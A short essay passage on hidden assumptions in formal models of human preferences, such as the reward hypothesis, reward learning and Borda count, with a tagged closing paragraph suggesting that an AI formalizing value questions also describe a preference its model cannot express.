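The proof that some tasks don't fit Sutton's hypothesis came seventeen years after the hypothesis, but Armstrong, Mindermann and Carey took only about a year to publish their criticisms of learning a person's rewards. Part of the connection with Borda count was published in 2014, before companies trained chatbots this way. As with the models of agents, these are only the assumptions that somebody noticed, and there may be others.

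An AI that formalizes a question about values will probably choose the same models, since they fill the literature it learned from and are the easiest to prove things about. A reader who sees "let *u* be the person's utility function" may not think to ask whether the person has one. It would help if the AI also had to describe a preference that its model can't express, such as the mother's wish for two different cups. The reader could then decide whether a preference like that matters to the question, which is easier than deciding whether people have utility functions.
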